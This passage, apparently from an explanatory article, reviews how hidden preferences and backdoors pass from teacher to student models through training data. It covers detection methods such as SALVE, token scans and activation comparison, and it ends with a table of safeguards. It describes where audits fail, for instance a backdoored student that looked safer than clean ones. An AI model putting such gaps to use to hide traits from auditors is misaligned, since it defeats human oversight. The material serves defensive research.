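SALVE also found the preference in data that had not changed the students trained on it. Llama 3 students hardly picked up preferences with the standard training method, but they did when Hu and colleagues added 16 random tokens to the system prompt during training and testing. A developer should therefore not treat one unaffected student as proof that a dataset is harmless.

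The method has been tested mainly on datasets built to contain a hidden trait. The recovered text can include invented details, and one prompt may describe only the strongest effect in the data. *Distill to Detect* (Talaei, 2026) also uses a deliberately limited adapter to expose hidden biases, made of trained vectors placed before the model's input.

### Are single-token concepts easier to detect?

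If training has raised a single-token name's probability in general, a preference for that name is probably easier to detect in the finished model, because the increase that makes the preference harmful is also evidence of it. If the name is split into several tokens, a token scan might instead flag a fragment such as "qu", which the auditor may not connect with "quoll".

Madl's near-perfect detection results are for single-token names, with no matched set of longer names for comparison, so they don't measure how much token count matters. Methods that recover meaning should depend less on token count. Minder and colleagues' method also revealed models trained on false facts about baking, which no single token could express.

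The advantage of single-token names doesn't extend to the training data. Animal preferences were hard to detect in number lists, even though many of the animals' names were probably single tokens. The preferences in phantom transfer were easier to detect. The type of data probably explains this difference better than the length of the name.

### Matching the safeguard to the problem

Checking the teacher for hidden behaviours is more promising than scanning the student's tokens. Madl also tried to expose a harmless imitation of a backdoor by training a prompt to make the student comply without the backdoor's trigger. On Gemma, the backdoored student complied less readily than clean students, so the test made it look safer than they did. Developers therefore need to know where a teacher came from and test it directly for the behaviours that worry them.

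| Problem | Most suitable safeguard | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Many under-trained tokens | Train the tokenizer on the model's text and remove unreachable entries | No known effect on covert transfer |
| Number lists from a possibly biased teacher | Paraphrase the prompts or mix model families | May not work for ordinary text |
| A fine-tuned teacher that promotes one name fragment | Ban that fragment | Prompted teachers can express the trait in other ways |
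| A student with one unusually likely token | Scan for the token and edit its output row | Misses behaviours |
| A dataset with an unknown trait | Search for a prompt that explains the data | Tested mainly on deliberately biased datasets |
| A fine-tuned model with an unknown trait | Compare its activations with the base model's | Mixed training data can hide the trace |
| A possible hidden behaviour | Test the teacher and student in situations that would reveal it | The auditor must know what to look for |
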